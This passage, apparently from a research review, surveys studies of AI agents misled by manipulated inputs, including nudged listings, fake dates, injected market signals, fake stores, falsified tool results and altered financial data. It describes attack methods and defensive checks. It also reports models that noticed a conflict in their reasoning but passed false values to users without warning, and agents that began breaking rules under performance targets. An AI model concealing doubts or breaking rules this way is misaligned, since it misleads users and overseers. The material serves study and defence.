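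Order, rating, price and nudges all strongly affected what the agents bought, and the nudges worked even when the products were otherwise identical. Cherep and colleagues describe the models as following brittle, simple heuristics. A user's stated preference, such as a tight budget, acted almost like a hard rule. This fits the near ties in ACES. An agent that in effect sorts by one field and then another has points where a small change flips its choice, even if nobody gave it a threshold, and an attacker can find those points by trial and error.

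In ABxLab, people responded far less than agents to the same manipulations. This suggests that changing a listing can bring a greater reward when an agent makes the purchase than when a person reads the same page. ACES seems to point the other way. It estimates that a 1% price increase reduces sales of a product with a small share by roughly 1.6% to 2.2%, which is similar to published estimates for human shoppers. But this comparison is less direct than ABxLab's, because it covers only price and takes its human figures from other studies.

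A nudge is false data if it makes a false factual claim. "Only 2 left", for example, is a claim about stock, and it is false if the warehouse is full. A slogan is closer to praise. ABxLab shows that both kinds of text can shift an agent's choice, but the agents could not check the stock.

### False publication dates

The last field in the headphones record was a timestamp, and dates also influence models. Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?* They studied reranking, where a conventional search engine finds 100 passages and a language model then ranks them by relevance. They used 129 queries from two standard test collections and seven models, from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-4o.

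Each model first ranked the original passages. The researchers then put an invented publication date in front of every passage and had the model rank them again. They gave the last-ranked passage the newest date, 1 January 2025, and dated each other passage one year earlier than the one below it, so the top passage dated from 1926. If the models had ranked only by date, newest first, the order would have reversed and the average date of the top ten passages would have been 90 years later.

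The real shift was much smaller, with the top ten becoming 0.8 to 4.8 years newer on average, depending on the model and the collection. The shift was largest for Llama 3 8B and smallest for GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 72B. A typical passage moved two to five places, but some moved much further, including one that rose 95 places. A false date therefore rarely changes the whole list much, but it can occasionally lift a passage from near the bottom to near the top.

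Dates may not explain even all of this shift. The top ten passages carried the oldest dates by design, so any reshuffling, including random changes caused by the extra text, would have made the top ten newer. The next ten places are more informative because passages there could have become older or newer, and in most cases they also became newer. Fang and colleagues also tested pairs of passages that human judges had rated equally relevant. They gave the passage a model had preferred a date of 1980 and the other a date of 2025, and the preference reversed in up to 25% of cases on average. Putting the same date on both passages would have shown how many of those reversals came from merely adding a date.

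The findings still matter for agents that search before they act, since these agents are more likely to receive documents near the top of the list. Changing a date also takes little effort. Fang and colleagues note that most updates to web pages are minor edits, such as a corrected typo, yet they reset the "last updated" date. The new date makes the content seem more current than it is, but a check against the server's records would find nothing wrong because the date is accurate. A preference for new pages is sensible for some requests, such as one for today's opening hours. In the tests, however, relevance was the only criterion, and the invented dates had no connection to the passages' contents.

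### When the values stay the same

Pricing agents can change their decisions even when every number they receive is correct. In *Market Signal Injection*, Lee and Park (2026) simulated markets in which two or three firms each had a language model set their prices for 300 rounds. In each round, the agents received recent prices and their own firm's profits, then set a new price. One firm could edit the market information that reached a rival's agent, but not the rival's instructions or model. This might be possible in practice if an intermediary formats the price data for both firms, though Lee and Park do not report that anyone has done it.

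They tested three kinds of edit, none of which told the agent what price to set.

- A different number format, such as "147 cents" instead of "1.47"
- A different order for the firms in the price history
- An added sentence about the market, for example that conditions were stagnating and demand was weakening

Simulated customers chose between the firms by a logit formula like the one in ACES, with an extra option to buy nothing. To measure the damage, Lee and Park used an index of average profits:

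Δ = (π̄ − πᴺ) / (πᴹ − πᴺ)

π̄ is the firms' average profit over the last 50 rounds, πᴺ is their profit under ordinary competition, and πᴹ is their profit if they set prices jointly, as a monopoly would. The index is 0 at competitive profit and 1 at monopoly profit. With the study's costs and demand, two firms break even at an index of about −1.95.

The sentence about stagnation had the largest effect. In two-firm markets run by Gemma 2 9B, it lowered the index from −0.15 to −3.84, so the firms went from slightly below competitive profits to selling at a loss. Only one agent received the sentence, but its price cuts affected the other firm through the market. The index fell by 2.8 for Llama 3.1 8B and by 0.7 for Qwen2.5 7B. Larger models weren't always less affected. Compared with Qwen's 7B model, the 14B model reacted twice as strongly and the 72B model about half as strongly. For Llama 3.1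 70B, the index still moved by 1.9.

Changing the format or order sometimes helped the firms. For Llama 3.1 8B, the format changes raised the index by 1.3 on average, from well below the competitive level to about that level. An attacker trying to hurt a rival this way might help it instead. The result reflects the model's poor pricing as much as the attack, because an agent whose profits depend on whether prices appear in dollars or cents was not pricing well to begin with.

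Changing the format or order doesn't change the facts, so these effects are robustness failures, not effects of false data. The sentence saying that demand is weakening is harder to classify. It is false, because demand in the simulation is fixed, and if it were true, the firm would want its agent to take it into account. By that test, it is false data in prose. Lee and Park instead treat it as framing that carries no information, because demand is fixed. Neutral sentences in the same position did not explain the price cuts, which suggests that the agents were responding to the claim itself.

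Lee and Park removed the effect of these sentences by deleting every line labelled as a market signal, but in a real market this would also delete true reports of weakening demand. They also tried keeping the price at or above cost, within 15% of the last price, and between $1.00 and $2.50. These limits reduced the damage but left substantial distortion, because an agent can still make many bad decisions within the permitted range.

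### Fake shops and simulated scams

The studies so far changed what agents read about real or simulated goods, but scammers can also invent the seller. Microsoft and Arizona State University tested hundreds of agents in a simulated market called Magentic Marketplace. The OECD's *Microsoft's AI Agents in Simulated Marketplace Fall for Scams and Show Vulnerabilities* reports that the agents were easy to manipulate, fell for scams and did badly at comparison shopping. A headline in the OECD's collection of press coverage says that only one model resisted every attempt. The OECD's summary groups the manipulations together, so it doesn't separate the effect of a false credential or review from that of persuasion or injected instructions.

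By November 2026, scammers were using AI to copy online stores, and CBS News' *Your AI shopping agent may not spot a fake online store* (2026) reported that agents often couldn't tell the copies from the originals. Focal News' *AI Shopping Bots Can Be Fooled by Fake Online Stores* (2026) reported that Spokeo, a data aggregator, had found 65 shops imitating 60 brands by mid-November. Podqi, which monitors intellectual property infringement, asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity where to buy particular brands, and more than 18% of the answers drew on a fake, infringing or invalid website. Perplexity sent people looking for Stussy clothing to us-stussy.com and called it the brand's official site, but the real address is stussy.com.

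In a similar case that came up in June, scammers built copies of the website of Russell & Bromley, a British shoe retailer, after it stopped operating independently. Android Authority's *ChatGPT was caught recommending fake scam stores* reported that ChatGPT recommended some of these copies. TechSpot reported that ChatGPT's operators removed the sites from its search index. That deals with known copies, but scammers can now put up a new one within hours.

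These reports come closer to successful deception than any of the experiments, because the shops were real frauds and the systems could in principle have looked for contrary evidence. Spokeo's warning signs include an odd web address, no company phone number and prices that seem too good to be true, all of which software could check. However, Podqi's 18% includes invalid websites as well as fakes and counts answers rather than purchases, so it doesn't measure how often fraud succeeds. It also comes from a company whose business is finding such infringements. An agent with preferences like those in ACES would also score a listing higher for a discount that it should treat as a warning.

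## How often agents accept false tool results, and whether checking helps

Counting how often an agent accepts a false value is easier than judging how often it should have recognized the value as false. Agents use tools to get information that their models lack, so when a search tool returns a rating of 4.6 for C, the agent has no better figure to use. A high acceptance rate may only mean that the agent is working as its developers intended.

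*Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with two measures. The adoption rate is how often an agent carries a false value into its final answer when it sees one. The override rate is the adoption rate on questions the agent answers correctly without the tool. If an agent sees a false value in 100 cases and repeats it in 60, its adoption rate is 60%. If it can answer 50 of those 100 questions correctly without the tool, and it repeats the false value in 20 of the 50, its override rate is 40%.

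The override rate is better evidence of misplaced trust, though it isn't conclusive. Even when a model can correctly name a head of government from memory, there is some reason for it to accept a newer search result. The measure also can't be applied to C's rating, because no model can supply that rating from memory.

### Fourteen models and three tools

Yang and colleagues tested 14 models with three tools and falsified only the part of each tool result that was relevant to the answer. They also asked each model every question three times with no tool, and counted a question as known to the model if at least two answers were correct.

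The web search test used 418 factual questions. Agents wrote their own queries, and a language model then rewrote the results to support a false answer. For a question about the German chancellor, the false answer could be a former chancellor (Olaf Scholz), the answer to an unrelated question (11) or an invented person (Teslan Fengrave).

In the second test, agents had to summarise three named documents with the help of a sub-agent, another language model that reads a document and reports back. The researchers replaced one main claim in the sub-agent's report with a false one. For example, in a report on the paper that introduced the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, they changed the text to say that the Transformer relied on convolution instead of attention.

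The third tool was a code executor, which runs programs the agent writes. Agents used it for 300 arithmetic problems, and the researchers changed every number o in the output to

o′ = s × o × r  or  o′ = s × o ÷ r, where r = 1 + p/100

Here p sets the size of the error, and s is either +1 or −1, so half the false results had the wrong sign. With p = 25, the tool returned 250, 160, −250 or −160 when the true result was 200. In the more plausible version of the test, p ranged from 1 to 100.

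The table gives averages over the 14 models for the most plausible kind of falsehood.

| Tool | Accuracy without the tool | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 54.7% | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Sub-agent | 28.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code executor | 85.3% | 35.5% | 33.5% |

No model resisted false results from all three tools. Muse-Glimmer-30B adopted 4.9% of the false results from the code executor but 67.7% of those from web search. GPT-5.4-nano solved 94% of the arithmetic problems on its own, but it still reported the tool's false number 60% of the time on problems it could solve.

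The 68% figure for search applies to an attacker with a lot of control. The attack rewrote every result that addressed the question, including those from follow-up searches, and removed the true answer. A dishonest tool provider could do roughly the same. A seller or reviewer can change only one listing among many, and the other results would contradict the false one, so 68% is probably too high for them.

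Agents did worse when they had to combine tools. On 54 problems that required looking up a fact and then calculating with it, six models averaged more than 98% accuracy when the tools returned correct results. When both tools returned false results, accuracy fell to 20% with web search and 26% with a sub-agent. On questions about long documents, agents that relied on a sub-agent's false report adopted its answer 94.7% of the time, and the override rate was 91.9%. That override rate is less meaningful because the questions had four options. A model guessing at random would get at least two of three attempts right about 16% of the time, so some of the answers the agents supposedly knew were probably lucky guesses.

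### Which false values agents accept

Agents accepted false results much more often when they were plausible. In web search, they adopted a plausible wrong answer 68.0% of the time, an invented one 36.9% of the time and an unrelated one 12.6% of the time. If a question asks for the name of a chancellor, a model can tell that "11" is wrong, but it has a harder time ruling out a politician it has never heard of.

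The sign of a number mattered more than the size of the error. Agents adopted 56.3% of false numbers that kept the correct sign, compared with 14.7% when the sign was reversed. The 35.5% in the table is the average of the two. An attacker would have no reason to flip the sign and attract attention, so 56.3% is the better guide to how these agents would treat a carefully chosen false number. Even when the error was very large, with p between 101 and 10,000, agents still adopted 24.5% of the false numbers.

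Agents also adopted fewer false results when they could easily do the calculation themselves. They adopted 13% of false results for addition, 43% for multiplication and 57% for logarithms. In web search, they adopted 60% of false answers to questions whose answers never change and 77% where the answers change quickly. The higher rate is partly sensible, because a model should rely less on its memory for current events. But the override rate was still just above half for facts that never change. All 14 models could correctly name Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several switched to Albert II, a monkey, after seeing false search results.

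Stronger models don't reliably reject false tool results. Yang and colleagues found that larger models within each family generally accepted fewer false results, but not with every tool. They also gave 90 of the search questions to four models closer to the frontier.

| Model | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 52.0% | 36.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.3% | 33.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.2% | 40.0% |
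| Grok 4.6 | 48.9% | 34.9% |

These rates are lower than the averages for the 14 models but far from zero. They are also imprecise because each model answered each question only once with the tool and once without it. For Claude Sonnet 5, the 95% interval for the override rate runs from 14% to 55%.

Among small models, more capable ones can defer more to tools. In *When the Tool Decides*, Wang and Vemuri (2026) asked agents to sort research papers by subject with the help of a graph neural network, a model that classifies items partly by how they are linked. The agent's answer matched the tool's in 60% of cases with a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 and in 98% with a 7-billion-parameter version. This agreement is not a problem if the tool is the better classifier, but a developer who expects the agent to add its own judgement would get almost none from the larger version.

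### When the agent has the right answer

Agents often adopt a false value even when the reasoning they write before answering mentions a problem with it. Yang and colleagues examined 355 runs in which a reasoning version of Qwen3-30B reported a false number from the code executor. In 312 of them, the model's reasoning mentioned a conflict or a problem with the result, and in 259 it contained the correct number. None of the 355 final answers warned the user. The larger Qwen3-235B warned the user in 12 of 173 such runs, although its reasoning had mentioned a conflict in 166.

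Across all 14 models, only 4.2% of the final answers that passed on false search results or false numbers included a warning. Muse-Glimmer-30B produced most of those warnings, and without it the rate was 1.5%. Agents also tended to make more calls when the results were false, especially to the code executor, which is another sign that they had noticed a problem. Researchers have likewise seen that an agent giving financial advice can detect tampering and still recommend the stock.

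The count of conflicts is generous because it includes remarks about rounding and formatting. There is also much less evidence from the reasoning of other companies' models, because OpenAI and Google provide only summaries of it. For one Gemini model, only 3 of 214 relevant runs with the code executor had a readable summary.

When six of the models received the same false numbers as statements from the user instead of tool results, adoption fell from 40.2% to 1.8%. The models could evidently do much of the arithmetic and reject a wrong answer, yet they rarely did so when the number came from a tool. The instructions may explain part of the difference, because the prompt for the code executor told agents to use the tool to solve the problem. For web search, it made little difference whether the false results came from the tool or the user.

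In *ToolGate*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2026) measured how tool calls changed agents' answers to questions about images. The tools read text, detected objects or estimated depth, and the researchers had the agent pick an answer before and after each call. Of 15,782 calls, 11.8% turned a wrong answer into a right one, 9.9% turned a right answer into a wrong one, and the rest did not affect whether the answer was right.

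The tools sometimes made mistakes, though no attacker was involved. In 309 sampled cases, the agent had the right answer and the tool result was wrong. The agent switched to a wrong answer in 43 of them (13.9%). Liu and colleagues call this a rough estimate because another model judged whether the tool was right, and two rounds of judging disagreed on 35% of the sampled calls.

Inserting a false report had a much stronger effect. When a tool correctly reported an object in a photograph, the model gave a probability of 0.993 that the object was visible. When the tool falsely reported that the object wasn't there, the probability fell to 0.142, even though the model also had the photograph. Telling the model to distrust tools that contradicted the image raised the probability only to 0.461. The unintentional mistakes in the first test could be of any kind, while the false report contradicted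 the exact fact in question, as an attacker's would.

To keep some results out of the conversation, Liu and colleagues trained a small classifier to predict, before each tool call, whether the call was worth making. It cut the average number of calls per question from 2.7 to 1.0 and kept accuracy about the same. Fewer calls save money and limit exposure to bad results, but the classifier can't tell a true value from a false one because it decides before the result exists.

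### Instructions, labels and retraining

Yang and colleagues tried several ways to make agents more careful. The simplest was to add an instruction to the prompt. In one version, they told the agent to compare the tool result with what it already knew. In another, they told it to look for independent evidence if the two conflicted, and in a third, to tell the user about any conflict. The table shows average adoption rates for six models.

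| Added instruction | Web search | Sub-agent | Code executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% | 39.0% | 40.2% |
| Compare | 67.6% | 29.3% | 31.2% |
| Verify | 70.0% | 35.2% | 30.4% |
| Disclose | 72.0% | 38.0% | 38.6% |

All three helped a little. Yang and colleagues prefer the instruction to verify, because the instruction to compare lowered accuracy when the tool results were not falsified, from 94.2% to 90.9% for web search and from 68.1% to 63.7% for the sub-agent. The drop in web search came almost entirely from one model, Qwen3-30B, whose accuracy fell from 90.7% to 71.5%. Accuracy hardly changed for the other five models, so a developer using one of those might reasonably choose the instruction to compare.

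Agents had little chance of catching the false results by checking them. A second search went through the same rewriting, the sub-agent repeated the same report, and the code executor always multiplied every number by the same factor. Agents had no independent source, so they could only check results against their own knowledge. They could, however, have exposed the code executor's factor by printing a known number, such as 1.

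The researchers also labelled the search results by reliability. When they told agents to consider the labels, marking a false result as low reliability lowered adoption from 75.4% to 70.3%, and marking it as high reliability barely changed it, at 74.9%. Without that instruction, no label had a clear effect on average. So even a provider that correctly warned agents about a bad source would have prevented few of the errors.

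Retraining did no better. The most consistent method trained a model on pairs of responses to the same false result, so that it would prefer the one that didn't accept it. This lowered adoption of false results by about one to five points in three models. Training on examples of successful answers raised GPT-OSS-20B's adoption by 12 points and lowered its accuracy with tools that returned correct results by 11. Each training set had only a few hundred examples, so these results don't rule out that a large developer could do much better.

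One experiment suggests that models hold information about whether a tool result is false, which better training could teach them to use. The researchers trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of three models just after the code executor returned a result. It distinguished true results from false ones almost perfectly, even in runs where the model went on to accept both. The researchers then shifted that activity toward the pattern associated with false results while the model was answering. A small shift reduced how often Qwen3-30B accepted false results from 58% to 45%. A large shift reduced it to 3%, but the model then solved only 10% of the problems when the tool returned correct results, down from 100%. The classifier probably worked because these models can do much of the arithmetic themselves, which would not help it detect a false product rating.

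### True tables behind false results

In the tests so far, agents had to compare a tool's results with their own knowledge or perception. In *When Tools Silently Lie*, Zifu Tao and Changqing Yin gave them a better reference, the original data. In their benchmark, ToxicBench, agents analyse tables of sales, stock, marketing campaigns or clinic records. A program called a proxy lets the agent's tool run normally, then changes the result before the agent receives it. The table stays correct, so an agent can find the right answer by going back to the original rows.

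They ran 118 tasks with a GPT model in three common frameworks for building agents.

| Framework | Success with true results | Success with false results | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 99% | 67% | 32 points |
| smolagents | 98% | 59% | 39 points |
| AutoGen | 92% | 66% | 26 points |

These figures understate the effect on an agent that receives a false result. The proxy supplied false data only when an agent made a particular kind of tool call, and some agents never did, so the false data reached only 74% to 86% of the runs. If the smolagents runs that received no false data did as well as before, the overall fall of 39 points for smolagents means a fall of about 53 points among the runs that did receive it.

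In one of Tao and Yin's examples, an agent has to find the store with the highest revenue. The correct result is Store B, with $450,000, but the proxy returns Store A, with $450,000. This false result would pass a check that the amount is positive, that it falls within the usual range for a store, or even that it is the highest figure in the table. These checks would miss the error because they test only the amount, and the proxy changed only the store's name.

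A tool could do the same to the headphones by swapping the ratings of B and C. The three ratings would still be 4.4, 4.6 and 4.1, so their average, highest and lowest values would not change. But C would now have the 4.6, and the agent would buy it. To catch the swap, the agent would have to look up C by name in a record that still had the correct rating.

Other changes in ToxicBench included scaling a total, swapping the treatment and control groups of an experiment, and supplying an outdated description of a column's meaning. The next table averages the results over three models and three frameworks. Blind adoption is how often an agent that received false data gave the false answer without checking it or pointing out a problem.

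| What the proxy changed | Task success | Blind adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Scaled a total, average or rate | 50% | 62% |
| Swapped names in a ranking | 58% | 37% |
| Swapped a label | 59% | 55% |
| Reversed treatment and control | 59% | 50% |
| Supplied an outdated column description | 65% | 33% |
| Retrieved misleading rows or text | 69% | 22% |
| Exchanged the meanings of two columns | 96% | 0% |

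Agents were almost never misled by swapped column meanings, perhaps because the contents of the columns revealed the change. They did worst with scaled numbers. They could have caught these by redoing a short calculation, but they made a relevant new check only 21% of the time after receiving one.

### Checking is not the same as recovering

Tao and Yin recorded checking and recovery separately, because a wrong final answer doesn't show whether the agent failed to check or checked and still got it wrong. An agent has checked if, after receiving the false result, it makes a new tool call that produces relevant evidence. Writing that it has verified the answer doesn't count. It has recovered if it gives the correct answer after checking or after pointing out the problem. An agent can also check and still adopt the false answer, either because the check returned false data too or because the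 agent disregarded what the check showed.

They compared four procedures, all using Claude Haiku 4.5. The basic agent attempted each task once. An ordinary retry ran the whole task again without showing the agent its earlier answer, and used the second answer. Verification also ran the task twice, but gave the second run the first answer as an untrusted claim and asked the agent to check it against the source. The last procedure added a checklist to both runs, covering things like units, value ranges and whether each value belonged to the right name.

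| Procedure | Success with false results | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 89% | 17 seconds |
| Ordinary retry | 100% | 36 seconds |
| Verification | 90% | 34 seconds |
| Verification with checklist | 97% | 40 seconds |

The ordinary retry did best, even though its prompt didn't mention false data. The proxy changed only one result per task, and the tool was usually returning correct results again by the second run, so the agent could get the right answer just by repeating the task. A developer who tested only the checklist might have credited its wording for an improvement that came mostly from running the task again.

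The gap between retrying and verifying is less certain than it looks in the table. An automatic scorer produced these figures, and two human annotators later tested it by judging 200 runs, including 110 new runs on newly written numerical tasks. They agreed with the scorer in 96% of cases, but six of the eight disagreements involved verification, and in all eight the scorer had marked a correct answer as wrong. On the 20 tasks where the annotators could compare all four procedures, the scorer gave verification 80%, while the annotators gave it 100%, the same as the ordinary retry. Both procedures still did better than the basic agent's single attempt, which scored 80%.

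### When the check returns the same falsehood

Tao and Yin then controlled what the second attempt would find. They wrote 24 questions about three public tables of data on penguins, cars and bicycle rentals. Each tool result gave the answer three times, once as a number and twice as text. The agent still answered 20 of the 24 questions correctly when the proxy changed only the number, but none when it changed all three. A test that leaves a true copy of the value in the same result can therefore make an agent look far more careful than it is.

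On the second attempt, the agent either started again or reviewed its earlier work. Either way, it received a new result for the same query. The researchers ran each version twice.

| Second result | Correct after a retry | Correct after a review |
|---|---|---|
| True | 48 of 48 | 47 of 48 |
| False in all three forms | 0 of 48 | 0 of 48 |

Whether the agent recovered depended almost entirely on whether the new result was true. Neither retrying nor reviewing affected how well the other worked, and neither helped when the tool returned the false result again. The proxy changed only one kind of query, so an agent with a false average could have calculated the true one from the sum and the count. When the second result was false, none of the reviewing agents made another query. They treated two matching answers from the same tool as confirmation.

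In a larger test, the proxy could change results repeatedly, with a probability between 25% and 100% each time. Across 1,572 runs of the retry and the two verification procedures, the scorer found 101 in which the agent made a relevant check and then gave the false answer. In 78 of these, every relevant check had also returned false data. The other 23 each included at least one unaltered result, but an unaltered result doesn't always contain the answer, and the scorer could identify the correct answer in only one of those 23 runs. So most of these failures happened because the checks returned false data, not because agents ignored correct data.

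In Yang and colleagues' study, Qwen models often had the right number in their reasoning but reported the tool's number anyway. In ToxicBench, by contrast, agents that obtained a true result from a tool nearly always used it. Both findings would make sense if agents give more weight to a tool's output than to their own reasoning, though neither study tested this directly.

### Optional checks that agents rarely use

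Developers could give agents a checking tool and let them decide when to use it. Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi (2026), in *When Tools Lie*, compared this with a compulsory check, using 31 mathematics problems and two models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. A hidden program replaced at most one tool result per problem with a wrong answer. The agents worked under four policies:

- no checking step
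- a compulsory prompt, after the first answer, to reconsider the work before submitting again
- an optional reviewer, a new copy of the model that saw only the problem and the claimed result
- an optional tool that tested the result by a different mathematical method

| Policy | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| No checking step | 72.4% | 81.5% |
| Compulsory reconsideration | 100% | 100% |
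| Optional reviewer | 79.3% | 80.0% |
| Optional test by another method | 79.3% | 84.6% |

The optional checks were accurate but hardly used. Agents called the reviewer in 7 of 54 trials and got all seven right. They called the other checking tool in 19 of 55 and got 18 right. Some agents also checked in their own way, for example by redoing a calculation. The researchers split the success rate into two parts to show how much this mattered:

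P(S) = P(C) × P(S | C) + P(not C) × P(S | not C)

With the optional reviewer, agents made some kind of check in 37 of 54 trials and answered correctly in all 37. They also answered correctly in six of the 17 trials without a check, for a total of 43 correct answers out of 54, or about 80%. Under the compulsory policy, agents checked in 50 of 55 trials and answered correctly in all 55.

This doesn't prove that making agents call the reviewer every time would raise the success rate to 100%. Agents chose when to check, and may have checked mainly when the error was easy to spot. Part of the compulsory policy's success also came from the tool returning to normal. In 11 of the 55 trials, the agent repeated the same call and received the true result.

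In two of the logged trials, the compulsory prompt led the model to catch a false result it had otherwise accepted. Asked for the integral of 4x² from 1 to 3, Haiku received 156/5 instead of 104/3. With no checking step, it submitted the false value. When told to reconsider, it worked out the integral by hand, noticed the mismatch and corrected its answer. In the other trial, Sonnet had to find the remainder when 84 × 86 + 16 is divided by 19, and the tool returned 0 instead of 1. With the optional reviewer available, Sonnet correctly calculated the sum as 7,240 but wrote that the remainder was 0 and submitted it without calling the reviewer. Under the compulsory policy, it did the division and found the error.

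Checking can also lead agents to distrust true results. Under the compulsory policy, each model wrongly flagged a true result on one of 31 problems, a false-distrust rate of 3.2%, though this didn't lead to any wrong answers. If that rate held more generally and one in 1,000 tool results were false, an agent would raise about 32 false alarms for every false result it could catch. It can settle a false alarm about mathematics by redoing the calculation, but one about a price or rating could mean a lost purchase or a question to the user. The 3.2% rate rests on a single case per model, so the real ratio of false alarms to false results could be much higher or lower.

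### Results that give no reason to check

Agents seem to check more when something looks broken. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) tested agents built on four models on 30 tasks involving real files, databases and a local web server. The study covered nine kinds of ordinary fault, not attacks. Some were obvious, such as a permission error, while others returned only part of the data with no error message.

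The incomplete results did the most harm. Agents that received them stated a wrong or unsupported answer as fact in 38.3% of runs, compared with 15.3% when the system refused permission. In one case an agent received half of the rows, added them correctly, and reported the sum of $32,000 as total revenue. The true total was $48,750. As with the shop results that left out B, the data it received was accurate but incomplete. In 91% of the runs where the tool returned incomplete or garbled data, agents repeated the call at most once.

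Telling agents to report missing data and never make up values didn't help when tool results were incomplete. The rate of wrong answers went from 38% to 40%, probably because agents can't report gaps they haven't noticed. Kaynar and colleagues also had a stronger model watch the agent, backed by software that checked whether the figures in an answer appeared in the tool results. Across all faults, this reduced wrong answers given as fact from 17.3% to 10.8%. For incomplete data, it only reduced them from 38.3% to 32.1%, and the software checks alone didn't help. The same checks would pass a false rating of 4.6, since that number does appear in the tool result.

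Reasoning before acting did help. When the researchers stopped the agents from writing out their reasoning, the rate of wrong answers from incomplete data rose from 38% to 52%. This fits Yang and colleagues' finding that the reasoning versions of two Qwen models accepted fewer plausible falsehoods from all three tools.

An agent that runs a check may still misread what the check covers. In one case from *AgentAbstain* (2026), which tests whether agents know when not to act, Gemini 3 Flash called a tool to verify some evidence and concluded that the timestamps were "in full alignment". The problem was whether a person could plausibly have been in the recorded places at those times, which the tool didn't assess. An agent could make the same mistake with a schema check on C's record by assuming that a rating in a valid format is true.

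### Small tables and easy sums

Most of the tables in ToxicBench have between 3 and 12 rows, so an agent can read one in a single call and easily work out the answer again. A company's sales database may have millions of rows, and the agent would need a tool to add them up, possibly the same tool that gave the false total. The bicycle table in the public-data test has 17,379 rows, but the researchers fixed the first query and told the agent to review its work, so the test didn't show whether an agent would think to check a large table by itself. Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi point out that their problems were easy enough to solve mentally, and that compulsory reconsideration might help less with problems where the agent needs the tool.

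The researchers also didn't adjust their false values in response to what agents accepted. An attacker could try many values and keep the one that agents question least. This would raise adoption, but most attackers have less control than the researchers did. Real rates could therefore be higher or lower than those in the tables, depending on the attacker.

We also can't tell from the adoption rate how much harm follows. These tasks have one right answer, so an agent that adopts the false value fails. But a shopping agent can believe a false rating and still make the same purchase, as it would if C's rating rose only to 4.4 under the original rule. To predict the harm, we would need to know both the adoption rate and how sensitive the decision is to the false value on the same task, and none of these studies measured both.

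The biggest difference between ToxicBench and the headphones example is where the false value sits. ToxicBench altered the value between the table and the agent, and left the table correct. The seller of C changed the record itself, so a second search or a careful review of the original row would still show 4.6. The relevant result for a case like this is the 0 out of 48, and the agent would need a source that the seller can't edit.

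## False inputs to trading and financial advice agents

On 23 April 2013, hackers calling themselves the Syrian Electronic Army took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and falsely reported two explosions in the White House and an injury to Barack Obama. According to *Fake News, Real Crashes*, the S&P 500 index of large American companies lost an estimated $136 billion in value within three minutes. People and trading programs took the tweet as a fact from a trusted source and decided how to act on it, although it contained no instruction to sell.

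A test with one question and one right answer leaves out much of what happened that day. Traders' responses to the tweet depended on what they already owned, and each sale changed the starting point for their next decision. The index fell because many traders acted on the tweet at once; a single trader's mistake would hardly have moved it. Researchers have begun to look for these effects in agents that give investment advice or trade in simulated markets.

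### Advice based on false risk scores

*Sell Me This Stock* examines how eight language models advise investors when the models' tools return false data. *AgentDrift*, by Wu, Koshiyama and colleagues (2026), describes an earlier round with seven of these models. The researchers took conversations with ten investors from *Conv-FinRe* (2026), a set of advisory dialogues, and replayed 23 turns of each. In every turn, the agent received the investor's message, called tools for market data and news, and ranked three to five of ten stocks. It also kept a short record of the investor's risk tolerance and goals, and of recent recommendations. The researchers ran each dialogue twice with the same investor messages, once with clean data and once with manipulated data.

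Each stock in the market data had a risk score r from 1 (defensive) to 5 (speculative). In the manipulated run, the tool returned 6 − r instead, and the researchers changed the stock's other figures to match.

| Stock | Data | Risk score | Volatility | Largest past fall | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Procter & Gamble | clean | 1 | 12% | 8% | 6% |
| Procter & Gamble | manipulated | 5 | 24% | 16% | 3% |
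| Tesla | clean | 5 | 55% | 40% | 18% |
| Tesla | manipulated | 1 | 17% | 12% | 27% |

They also added three misleading headlines and a highly speculative fund with a displayed risk score of 1. The tool ranked stocks by how closely their scores matched the investor's risk tolerance, so the false scores moved unsuitable stocks up the list as well. Some of the effect may therefore come from the list's order, which also influenced shopping agents.

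The agents were not supposed to recommend stocks with a true score above 2 to cautious investors or above 3 to moderate investors. Given manipulated data, they recommended at least one unsuitable stock in 65% to 99% of turns, depending on the model.

Those figures overstate the effect of the false data, because the agents often gave unsuitable advice without it. In the seven-model round, the rate of unsuitable advice was 46% to 78% with clean data and 65% to 93% with manipulated data. The clean-data rate was high partly because five of the ten investors were cautious and only four of the ten stocks suited them, so any list of five stocks broke their risk limit. The manipulation also increased how far the riskiest recommendation exceeded the investor's limit, by an average of 0.13 to 0.48 points on the five-point scale.

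### What lasts from turn to turn

In 69 of 70 pairings of an investor with a model, the first unsuitable recommendation came in the first manipulated turn, and the agents hadn't corrected themselves by the 23rd turn. This could be because the tool misleads the agent again in every turn, or because an early falsehood gets into the agent's memory, for example as a higher risk tolerance, and distorts its advice from then on.

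Wu and colleagues separated the effects of corrupted tool data and corrupted memory using Claude Sonnet 4.6. When they manipulated the tool data but kept the memory clean, the agent gave unsuitable advice in 94.8% of turns, about the same as the 92.6% with both corrupted. They also scored how much the recommendations differed from those in the clean run, with 0 meaning the same stocks in the same order.

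| What changed | Difference from the clean run |
|---|---|
| Everything | 0.384 |
| Risk scores, by at most one point | 0.233 |
| Memory only | 0.186 |
| Headlines only | 0.176 |
| Nothing (a second clean run) | 0.174 to 0.230 |

The last row gives the range for the four models, including Claude, that the researchers accessed through online services. These models' answers vary from run to run, so even two clean runs differ. The memory and headline results both fall within the range that chance alone produced, although Wu and colleagues treat them as real effects. The evidence here for lasting harm through memory is therefore weak. The false data mattered for 23 turns mainly because the tool kept returning it throughout.

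The one-point shift is more worrying than it appears from its score. It led to unsuitable advice in 93.9% of turns, well above the highest rate for any model with clean data. A monitor that allowed each score to differ from a reference by one point would miss it, but would catch the full reversal every time.

Long tests also need a matching clean run because agents can start breaking rules even when their data is accurate. Ling, Han and Wang (2026), in *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm*, gave agents accurate data and rising performance targets over 30 periods. Some agents that had followed the rules at first began to break them. If a researcher had falsified the data in those runs and had no clean run for comparison, they could easily have blamed the false data for the violations.

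### Why the quality score hardly moved

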